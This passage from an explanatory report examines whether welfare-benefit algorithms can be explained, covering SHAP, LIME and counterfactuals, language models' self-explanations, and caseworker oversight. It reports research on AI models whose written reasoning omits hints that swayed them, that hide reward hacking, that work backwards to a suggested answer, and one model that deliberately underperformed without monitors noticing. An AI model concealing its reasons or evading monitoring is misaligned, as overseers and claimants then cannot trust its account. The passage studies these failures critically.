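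A city needs labels from randomly chosen people to validate a score like this. Rotterdam had some because it continued its random checks while it used the model. But the city withheld the labels from Lighthouse and did not reveal which people it had picked at random. As Lighthouse acknowledges, nobody outside the city can therefore tell whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 per cent of cases, that suggests a rate of about 32 per cent for the model, so roughly two in three people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the results for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the model's score is still a poor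 basis for searching someone's home.

American food aid has much better labels. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors interview them again and recalculate their benefits. Chohlas-Wood trained his model on two years of these reviews and set aside a third year for evaluation. But the public files leave out households that the auditors found ineligible.

### Shapley values and the choice of a reference person

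Better labels would make a score more trustworthy, but they wouldn't explain Dana's score. To explain a score, developers use post-hoc methods. The best known is SHAP, the technique behind the dashboard that Dutch officials hardly used. SHAP measures each input's contribution to the score using Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players.

It is not obvious how to share out a score because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In Lighthouse's tests, changing people from men to women raised the average score by 0.022 if they had no children and by 0.018 if they did. The credit due to gender therefore depends on whether it comes before or after children in the calculation. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order, which in this case gives 0.020. In general, the contribution of input i is

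φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the rest have a reference person's values. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when input i also takes the claimant's value. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the claimant's score minus the reference person's score.

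A very simple invented model shows how much depends on the reference person:

score = 0.10 + 0.02 × months since last report + 0.05 × children

A claimant has three children and last reported her circumstances six months ago. Her score is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.37. Someone with two children who has just reported scores 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.20. Changing only this person's months to the claimant's value raises the score to 0.32, and changing only the children raises it to 0.25. Changing the months adds 0.12 whether it comes first or second, so they contribute 0.12 to the difference. In the same way, the children contribute 0.05.

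Someone who has no children and last reported five months ago also has a score of 0.20, but the result is quite different from hers.

| Reference person | Reference score | Contribution of months | Contribution of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months, 2 children | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 5 months, 0 children | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Both rows have the same model, claimant and gap of 0.17, and the arithmetic is exact, but the main "reason" changes from late reporting to having children. If the agency used the first reference person, it would tell the claimant about something she could correct. If it used the second, it would tell her that it had picked her out mainly for having three children, and she might well consult a lawyer. Both statements correctly explain why her score is higher than the reference person's, but a letter is unlikely to mention that person.

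In practice, SHAP usually averages over a set of reference people called the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this set changes the quantity SHAP estimates. *RelShap* (2026), however, argues that the choice makes a negligible difference as long as the possible background sets have similar distributions, and matters when one is badly skewed. Rotterdam's training data was badly skewed, so a developer who took the background from it would be comparing young claimants with a group in which almost no one was young and half had broken a rule.

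How a developer records an input can also affect the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant whose age looks less important once the developer groups ages into bands. In a later experiment, reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), banding an input changed the size of the contributions but hardly changed which inputs ranked highest. That result is reassuring for notices that only list the main factors, but less so for notices that give their sizes.

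### Local models and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered versions of the claimant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula, called a local surrogate model, to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real file. The formula's weights are the explanation. For the invented score, a fit in the original units would give 0.02 per month and 0.05 per child. LIME uses no reference person, so no choice of one can flip the explanation, but the surrogate may poorly match a model whose score changes abruptly near the claimant's file. LIME also picks its altered files at random, and in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, running it again changed the ranking of inputs more than banding did.

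A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the agency reviews every claim with a score above 0.30. If the claimant had reported two months ago instead of six, her score would have been 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.29, and her claim would not have been reviewed. This is the easiest of the three explanations to act on, and she can understand it without knowing the formula. But having two fewer children would also have brought her score below 0.30, so someone has to decide which change to tell her about. With 315 inputs, there may be thousands of such changes.

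| Method | Question it answers | Answer for this claimant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How do the inputs share the gap between her score and a reference score? | Months 0.12 and children 0.05, or 0.02 and 0.15 |
| LIME | How does the score change for files very like hers? | 0.02 per month, 0.05 per child |
| Counterfactual | What change would have kept her below the threshold? | Reporting two months ago |

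None of these answers gives a reason why late reporting should count against her. To justify the review, a caseworker would have to find one in the agency's rules.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

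They also compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from just seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Agreement varied a lot by type of data, and LIME and a common version of SHAP agreed closely on images. In a further study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

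That study is over four years old, and later work has questioned what the disagreement means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. The invented score supports this, since LIME gives a child more weight than a month and SHAP can put the months first, without either result being wrong. According to that paper, a method that gives a different order when rerun with the same settings is a more serious sign of instability. *XALIGN* (2026), by contrast, treats agreement between methods as the most informative result. Agreement gives a developer some reassurance, but two methods that alter files in similar ways can both be wrong.

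Other recent work compares models rather than explanation methods. An agency can often buy or train any of several models that are about equally accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) took pairs of models that made the same prediction and compared their SHAP explanations across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of cases, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8 per cent they shared none of the three. A claimant could therefore have received a different reason for the same result if the agency had chosen a different model.

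Retraining one model can have a similar effect. When two inputs carry much the same information, small random differences in training determine which of them the model uses more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their explanations and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. Their broader theoretical claims call for caution, partly because they misdescribe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, discussed below. They say it proves that two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The basic effect is still plausible for Rotterdam, which retrained its model every year and had about twenty overlapping language inputs. A woman whose circumstances had not changed could get a new main reason every year, even if each explanation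 was faithful to that year's model.

### What a contribution does not tell the claimant

A claimant who reads that "months since last report" added 0.12 to her risk score can't tell from this whether waiting longer would raise or lower the score, though she will probably conclude that it would raise it. Take two invented models that use only this input and give 0.20 at zero months. In model A, the score rises by 0.02 every month, reaching 0.32 at six months. In model B, it rises to 0.40 at four months, then falls by 0.04 a month, so it is also 0.32 at six months. If she is at six months and is compared with someone at zero months, SHAP gives a contribution of 0.12 in both cases, so she can't use it to tell which model scored her. At seven months, however, model A would give her 0.34 and model B would give her 0.28.

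*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average reference score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get on its own. With such methods, a user who tries to work out from the contributions how the model behaves near a given case may do no better than random guessing. Raising an input with a positive contribution may not raise the score, and an input with a contribution of zero may still affect it.

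The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend as model B does, which includes ordinary neural networks but not straight-line formulas like the invented score with months and children. It also concerns the worst case, and an agency's actual model may behave better, though Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets.

The suggested alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model many times and compare the scores. If a claimant wants to know whether reporting sooner would help, someone can change the months in her file and check the new score. Lighthouse did much the same when it changed the data to make everyone a man, then everyone a woman. This requires access to the model, which claimants don't have.

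### Explanations that hide a biased model

Unlike those in the examples so far, an explanation can also be deliberately misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could decide purely by race or gender while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. Others have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but an agency would have to know that a defence worked against whatever method its supplier had used to hide the model's reasons.

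Nobody has suggested that Rotterdam or the consultancy Accenture, which built the first version of its model, did anything of the kind. The demonstration matters more for procurement, because a supplier often provides both the model and the explanations and has an interest in both looking good. An agency that wants to know whether a model discriminates needs to run the model itself and compare results between groups, rather than rely on a chart of the most important inputs.

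### Finding faults during development

The best defence of explanation tools is that developers don't need them to be right every time. Engineers looking for bugs, like the ones Bhatt and colleagues studied, can treat an odd explanation as a clue, change the input, look at the data and retrain the model, and they lose only an hour if the clue doesn't help.

Rotterdam shows how this could have worked. Its internal evaluations already ranked age far above every other input. The training data included 52 young people, and the ranking was a very good reason to check that number, though not a reason to investigate anyone. The model's code also included a test for whether it flagged some groups too often. The city never ran that test, though it says it ran similar ones, found problems and changed the inputs four times before it gave up on the model in 2021.

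Researchers are also building such checks into tools. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a tool that uses explanations to inspect a model for unequal treatment, and reports that SHAP was more stable than LIME. An auditor can use a tool like this across thousands of cases, where a few misleading explanations matter less than one would in a letter to one person.

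A claimant is much less able than a developer to check an explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that someone who challenges a SHAP or LIME explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. The paper goes too far in saying that such explanations have no formal relationship to the model, because SHAP calculates its contributions from the model's own scores. But it is right about the practical difficulty. Suppose Dana receives a letter saying that her changes of address added 0.12 to her score. She can't rerun the model to check this, and she doesn't know whom the agency compared her with. Proving that she moved only once might lower her score, but it wouldn't prove anything about her income.

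## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

A risk score gives Dana's caseworker only a number, whereas a language model writes her a paragraph and, if she asks why it recommended refusing the claim, a further explanation. This seems to avoid the problems with SHAP and LIME, because the explanation comes from the same system as the recommendation and anyone can read it. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether such explanations are faithful, though mostly on exam questions and seldom on benefits claims.

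### Where agencies use language models

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, published in June 2026, describes US state projects at very different stages. Some states are rolling out chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Florida is still planning a system to check eligibility for SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, which lawmakers have included in the state's 2027 budget.

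Michigan's health department uses an "AI case reading tool" on SNAP cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool flags discrepancies, and the department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform that offers many models, so we can't tell from the name which model reads the files. The department's chief operating officer told state senators that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, while the tool could scan all of them before any money went out. He also said it would pick out the cases "most likely for fraud", which is a different aim from finding payment errors.

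States are in a hurry partly because a federal law of July 2025 will make any state with a SNAP payment error rate above 6 per cent pay part of the cost of benefits itself. Maryland's rate was 13.64 per cent in the 2024 financial year, which could cost it up to $240 million a year, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026). Maryland is now leading a multi-state project to build open-source AI tools for verifying claims, though the project was still a plan in January. The federal measure does not count wrongful rejections as errors, States Newsroom notes, so a tool that turned eligible people away would not raise a state's error rate.

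Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated all 50 states and Washington, D.C., mostly from public documents. Nearly every state had run a pilot, often with tools that summarise documents or draft text for staff. The report also claims that most states have moved beyond pilots and run working systems in some agencies, but it rated 26 of the 51 at the earliest stage of implementation and none at the most advanced. Code for America's Jenn Thom told StateScoop that not every AI tool suits tasks that need high accuracy or contain complex calculations, a description that fits income tests.

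Chatbots that only answer questions can do harm too. In 2024 The Markup asked New York City's official chatbot whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. The answer was no, although the city forbids landlords to turn tenants away because of their source of income. A claimant who believed this might never apply for a flat, and would then have no refusal letter to appeal against.

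### Why a fluent reason proves little

A language model produces text one piece at a time by estimating which word or part of a word should come next. When the caseworker types "Why did you recommend refusal?", the model generates a reply from Dana's file, the recommendation and the question. It doesn't look up a log of the earlier calculation, as a developer would with a rule engine. Its training text contains many refusals with reasons given, and income is a very common reason. So the model may well write that Dana's income is over the limit even if an irrelevant phrase in her employer's letter led it to recommend refusal.

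Asking the model to check itself may only produce another false answer. In a presentation for Colorado legislators, *AI in Government & what happens without explainability*, Harris (2025) recalls the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. The reply was yes, but the cases were not real.

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, told Axios that for over a year and a half the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". He eventually worked it out himself, but nobody can do that yet with a language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

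Newer "reasoning" models write step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the working to produce the answer. But the working need not include everything that affected the answer.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers test for omissions by adding something to a question that they expect to sway the answer, then checking whether it appears in the model's stated reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Biases like this lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost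 never mentioned the bias.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a caseworker should not take length as a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

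Young repeated the exercise on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He put 498 questions to each, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's role in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and bigger models did not reliably have higher rates. A second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

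| What the hint told the model | Cases where the answer switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags on the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
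| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates in Claude's column are the ones most like what a benefits file contains. A file may record that the agency refused the same person last year, or that a doctor or supervisor thinks the claim is weak. A model could follow such a note and then explain its decision in terms of income, without mentioning the note.

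The two right-hand columns also show how uncertain these figures are. For the professor hint, the same 2,034 pieces of reasoning were 54 per cent honest by one measure and 97 per cent by the other. A likely reason is that the word search accepted any mention of a professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case the model would not be at fault for leaving the hint out. It is safer to conclude that reasoning models often leave out something that influenced their answer than to quote an exact rate.

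Many products show only the final answer, so a caseworker may not see the chain of thought. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. This interpretation may be too suspicious, because short answers leave out most of the working anyway, but the caseworker may still not learn about the hint. An agency that wants to know what affected a recommendation should at least insist on keeping the reasoning.

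*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a different kind of omission when it gave models a task that depended on sticking to supplied sources. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but it had replaced the task with an assessment of safety, and a reader could not notice this without seeing the original instruction. Similarly, a benefits model told only to summarise an employer's letter might instead judge whether the letter was trustworthy, and an auditor would need the instruction as well as the reasoning to notice the change.

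*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler text to process before they answered. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. Because the filler contained no reasoning, the extra work must have happened inside the model, where no reader could see it.

### Finding influences that the reasoning omits

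An agency can look for hidden influences without relying on the model's account. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method for this and tests it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Other language models help to propose characteristics that might matter and to check the written reasoning. The method reports any characteristic that makes a statistically significant difference to the decisions but isn't mentioned in the reasoning. A search like this might find the irrelevant phrase in Dana's employer's letter, which a tester would have had no reason to try.

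An older experiment shows why comparing a model's decisions is better than asking about its principles. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) interviewed models, including GPT-3.5, about immigration decisions and also had them choose between applicants. In the interviews, the models answered that gender should not influence the decision, but their choices slightly favored women.

### An addition traced inside a model

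All these experiments infer what happened inside a model from its outputs, but Anthropic has also tried to trace the process directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. They built a replacement model, many of whose internal parts correspond to recognisable concepts, and used it to diagram which concepts led to which. Then they suppressed or swapped some of those concepts in the real model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

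One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model ran two processes in parallel. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The tracing found no sign that the model had used this method.

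Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to add in whatever way produced right answers and learned to explain addition from text written by people, but nothing required its explanation to match its method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three other models and also found a method different from the one taught in school. These models represent numbers as positions on a spiral and add by rotating them.

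The school method justifies the answer 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it, so an official can't use it to predict which other sums the model will get wrong.

Another example is more worrying for a benefits office. The researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out directly. When they also told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got a particular answer, it reasoned backwards from that answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, but wrote the steps in the usual forward order. A caseworker who writes "I make her income over the limit, please check" might receive a check produced in the same way. The written steps are sometimes true, though. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that the model had done the calculation it described.

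### What an auditor could learn from inside

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They chose their examples from these successes, and usually had a good idea beforehand of what they might find. An auditor has to examine whichever refusal is disputed, so she might spend days on Dana's claim and end up with a diagram full of gaps.

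A later technique gives results that are easier to read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word later. At any moment they can list the words whose patterns are active, including words that never appear in the output. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active before the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6, which shows that the "spider" pattern helped produce the original answer.

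This research shows that at least some of what a model reports about itself draws on its internal state. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude answered rugby. But these patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With the patterns removed, the model still did about as well on many routine tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions and pulling facts out of a passage. Reading the pay figures off a payslip is closer to those tasks than to a puzzle about spiders.

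An auditor with access to such a tool could look for words like "foreign" or "fraud" while the model reads a claim that contains neither. Finding them would be a good reason to investigate further. Finding nothing would prove much less, because the technique only detects concepts that fit in a single token (a word or part of one), and Anthropic calls the method imperfect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. An agency that rents a closed model usually receives only text, so its auditors couldn't run the technique without the supplier's cooperation.

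Suppliers can also make written reasoning less informative as they improve their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning was less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately performed badly without the monitors noticing.

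OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. None of this concerned benefits, but an agency should be bothered that the usefulness of written reasoning depends on design choices the agency has no say in. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts who fear that Astra's reported design, which repeats more of its processing internally, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

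### The same claim on another day

Unlike a rule engine, a language model may give Dana a different result each time, because the software that runs it usually chooses each next word partly at random. Suppose the model recommends refusing her claim in two runs out of ten. If a thousand people had files like hers and the agency ran each file once, about 200 would get a recommendation to refuse, purely by chance. Each recommendation would come with its own fluent reason. A reviewer who reran one of the refused claims would probably get an approval, and might conclude that somebody had already fixed the problem.

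Harris told the Colorado legislators that general-purpose models rarely give reproducible results, and urged them to allow only explainable systems for consequential decisions. Agencies can reduce the variation by turning off random sampling, as Young did in his experiments, though this doesn't always remove it. Harris also credits older systems with traceable logic, which is rather generous. Rotterdam's model would have given the same woman a score of 0.6661 every time, but she still wouldn't have known why.

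Small differences in the text of a claim can also affect a model's answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) included 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, and compared how often the models told people from different groups that they qualified. The only clue to a person's group was how they wrote. The rules are the same for everyone, so a difference between groups would be an error for at least one of them. Many claimants write to an agency in a second language or in a panic, and a tester who writes in tidy official English would not find these errors.

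In a task based on disability certification, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found that neither the order of the information nor the type of photograph significantly affected the decisions of models or human experts. Both groups were still inconsistent. The models scored far higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, which measures how readily someone admits that they might be wrong. Their scores were unrelated to how consistently they decided, so a model that writes "I may be mistaken" is no safer to rely on.

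An agency may test a model in January and find in June that the supplier has replaced it with a newer version under the same name. If the model that agreed with experienced caseworkers on 970 of 1,000 old claims is replaced by a version that also agrees on 970, the score stays the same, but the new version may disagree on 30 different claims. Then 60 people would get a different result, and for 30 of them a right answer would have become a wrong one. The agency would see this only if it kept the old results and compared them with the new ones claim by claim.

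It can be hard to know whether a model has changed. When Young tested DeepSeek-R1, he found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent, against the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues had reported. He attributed the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model, but could not tell how much each contributed. Code for America found that states publish little about how they monitor models for changes in performance or what they do when a model is retrained. Some states may have good unpublished procedures, but a claimant's lawyer would have no way to tell.

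### What written reasoning is good for

Some researchers think the experiments with hints have made people too pessimistic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". A model can often use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to complete a long task. Monitoring also doesn't require a perfect record. If a model's reasoning mentions a claimant's nationality in only one out of five cases where nationality mattered, it doesn't explain the other four decisions, but it would still alert an auditor who read a few hundred cases. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

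People can't reliably explain their own reasoning either. In a 1970s experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choice by the stockings' quality, and none mentioned position. Similarly, a caseworker who distrusts a claimant because of her accent may sincerely write that the documents were incomplete. So it would be unfair to hold a language model to a standard of self-knowledge that officials don't meet.

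That argument is sound as far as it goes, but a judge can also question an official under oath, and her supervisor can retrain or remove her. Her biases affect only the claims she handles, while a model's affect every office that uses it. The model's one advantage is that a tester can give it the same file a hundred times with one word changed, and earlier attempts will not affect its answers. The comparison with people is a good argument for running such tests rather than accepting an official's or a model's explanation without them.

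Written reasoning is most useful when a caseworker treats it like a flagged discrepancy, as a set of statements to check against the file. The check is necessary because a language model can invent sources, as one did in an audit report on the Australian welfare system that Harris cites. Some researchers want software to do part of this checking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025), for example, compares welfare explanations with a formal version of the law.

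A reason can pass every such check and still mislead the claimant if it is only one of several. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that an applicant who learns of only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. If Dana's savings are above the limit but the agency tells her only that a payslip is missing, she may spend a month getting the payslip from her employer and still be refused. The paper recommends that an explanation name every reason or at least warn that there are others.

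## Do caseworkers catch the system's errors?

Agencies often answer concerns about their software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Michigan's health department says this about its case reading tool, and the Dutch city that uses Avola also leaves the decision to the caseworker. This safeguard works only if the caseworker would notice a wrong output and could do something about it.

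Because of the weekly-pay error in Dana's claim, the screen shows an income of $3,683 a month and a recommendation to refuse. To catch the mistake, the caseworker has to open the payslip, if the system lets her see it, and know that two-week pay needs a different conversion. If that takes ten minutes and she has to finish 60 claims in a seven-hour day, she is already over the seven minutes she has for each. She also needs a way to change the result and a manager who won't hold it against her. Some offices might require a written reason only when she overrules the software, which would make refusing Dana quicker and safer for the caseworker, even if the figure looks odd.

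Accurate software can make people check less. If the system is right about 97 claims in 100, nearly all of a caseworker's checks will confirm correct results, and after a few months she will probably stop checking every claim. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described this tendency, called automation bias, in 1990s studies of aircraft cockpits, where the people checking had strong reasons to stay alert.

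### A chatbot experiment with food-aid caseworkers

The most direct evidence on benefits comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes. These caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, but they don't decide claims.

The researchers first built a set of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They based the topics on errors that auditors find in real cases, such as unreported income, and used GPT-4 to help write the questions. Two experts confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are at least 60 or have a legally recognised disability can do so.

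Each caseworker answered 45 questions and was asked not to look anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy | Gain over the control group |
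|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

The questions were meant to be hard, and guessing would have scored 20 to 25 per cent, so the control group's 49 per cent is less alarming than it looks. Even the worst chatbots raised scores on average.

Across all the chatbots, caseworkers averaged 70.4 per cent, a gain of about 21 percentage points. An evaluation of a chatbot from Nava, a company that took part in the research, reported a 40 per cent improvement. The two figures are probably compatible, because a rise from 49 to 70.4 per cent is a relative improvement of about 44 per cent. If the 40 per cent meant percentage points, caseworkers starting from 49 per cent would have reached 89 per cent, far above even the group with nearly perfect suggestions.

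The experiment didn't test caseworkers using Nava's live product. When the researchers tested Nava's chatbot on the multiple-choice questions, it got 85 per cent right. On a sample of 89 questions that it had to answer in its own words, as it would in an office, it got 76 per cent right.

### What a wrong suggestion does

Caseworkers were less accurate when the chatbot gave them a wrong suggestion, which the averages don't show. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues found that the control group got 38 per cent right. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points, and a correct one raised it by about 35.

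Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Caseworkers in the control group, who saw no suggestions, answered 75 per cent of these correctly. Among caseworkers shown wrong suggestions, accuracy was about two-thirds lower, roughly what guessing would achieve. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

These results allow a rough estimate of how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 50. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

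10p − 50(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is more than 50/60, or about 83 per cent. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away about 9, so the chatbot needs to be right only 9/54 of the time, or about 17 per cent. A chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time on both would therefore help a lot with hard questions and do slight harm on easy ones. An agency could get most of the benefit by offering suggestions only on topics that its staff find difficult.

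The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was. They said they followed about 70 per cent of suggestions, with no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. They also didn't always follow correct suggestions. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

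Gosciak and colleagues call this second pattern an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. The name is a little unfair to the caseworkers, who had no way to check a particular suggestion or to know that their chatbot was perfect. Telling them to trust it more would have raised scores in this group but lowered them in a group with a poor chatbot.

Suggestions didn't save time either. The typical caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without. About 37 per cent of participants failed a demanding test of careful reading. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers also get distracted, and the results without them were in the same direction.

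State eligibility workers, who do decide claims, have more training in SNAP and fewer programmes to remember, so they might be better at resisting bad advice. They can also check it against their files. But the experiment left out some difficulties of real work, since nobody had to phrase a question to the chatbot or deal with a queue of claimants.

### Hiring, lending and child welfare

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether people notice discrimination. In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the professionals'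 own biases still affected their choices.

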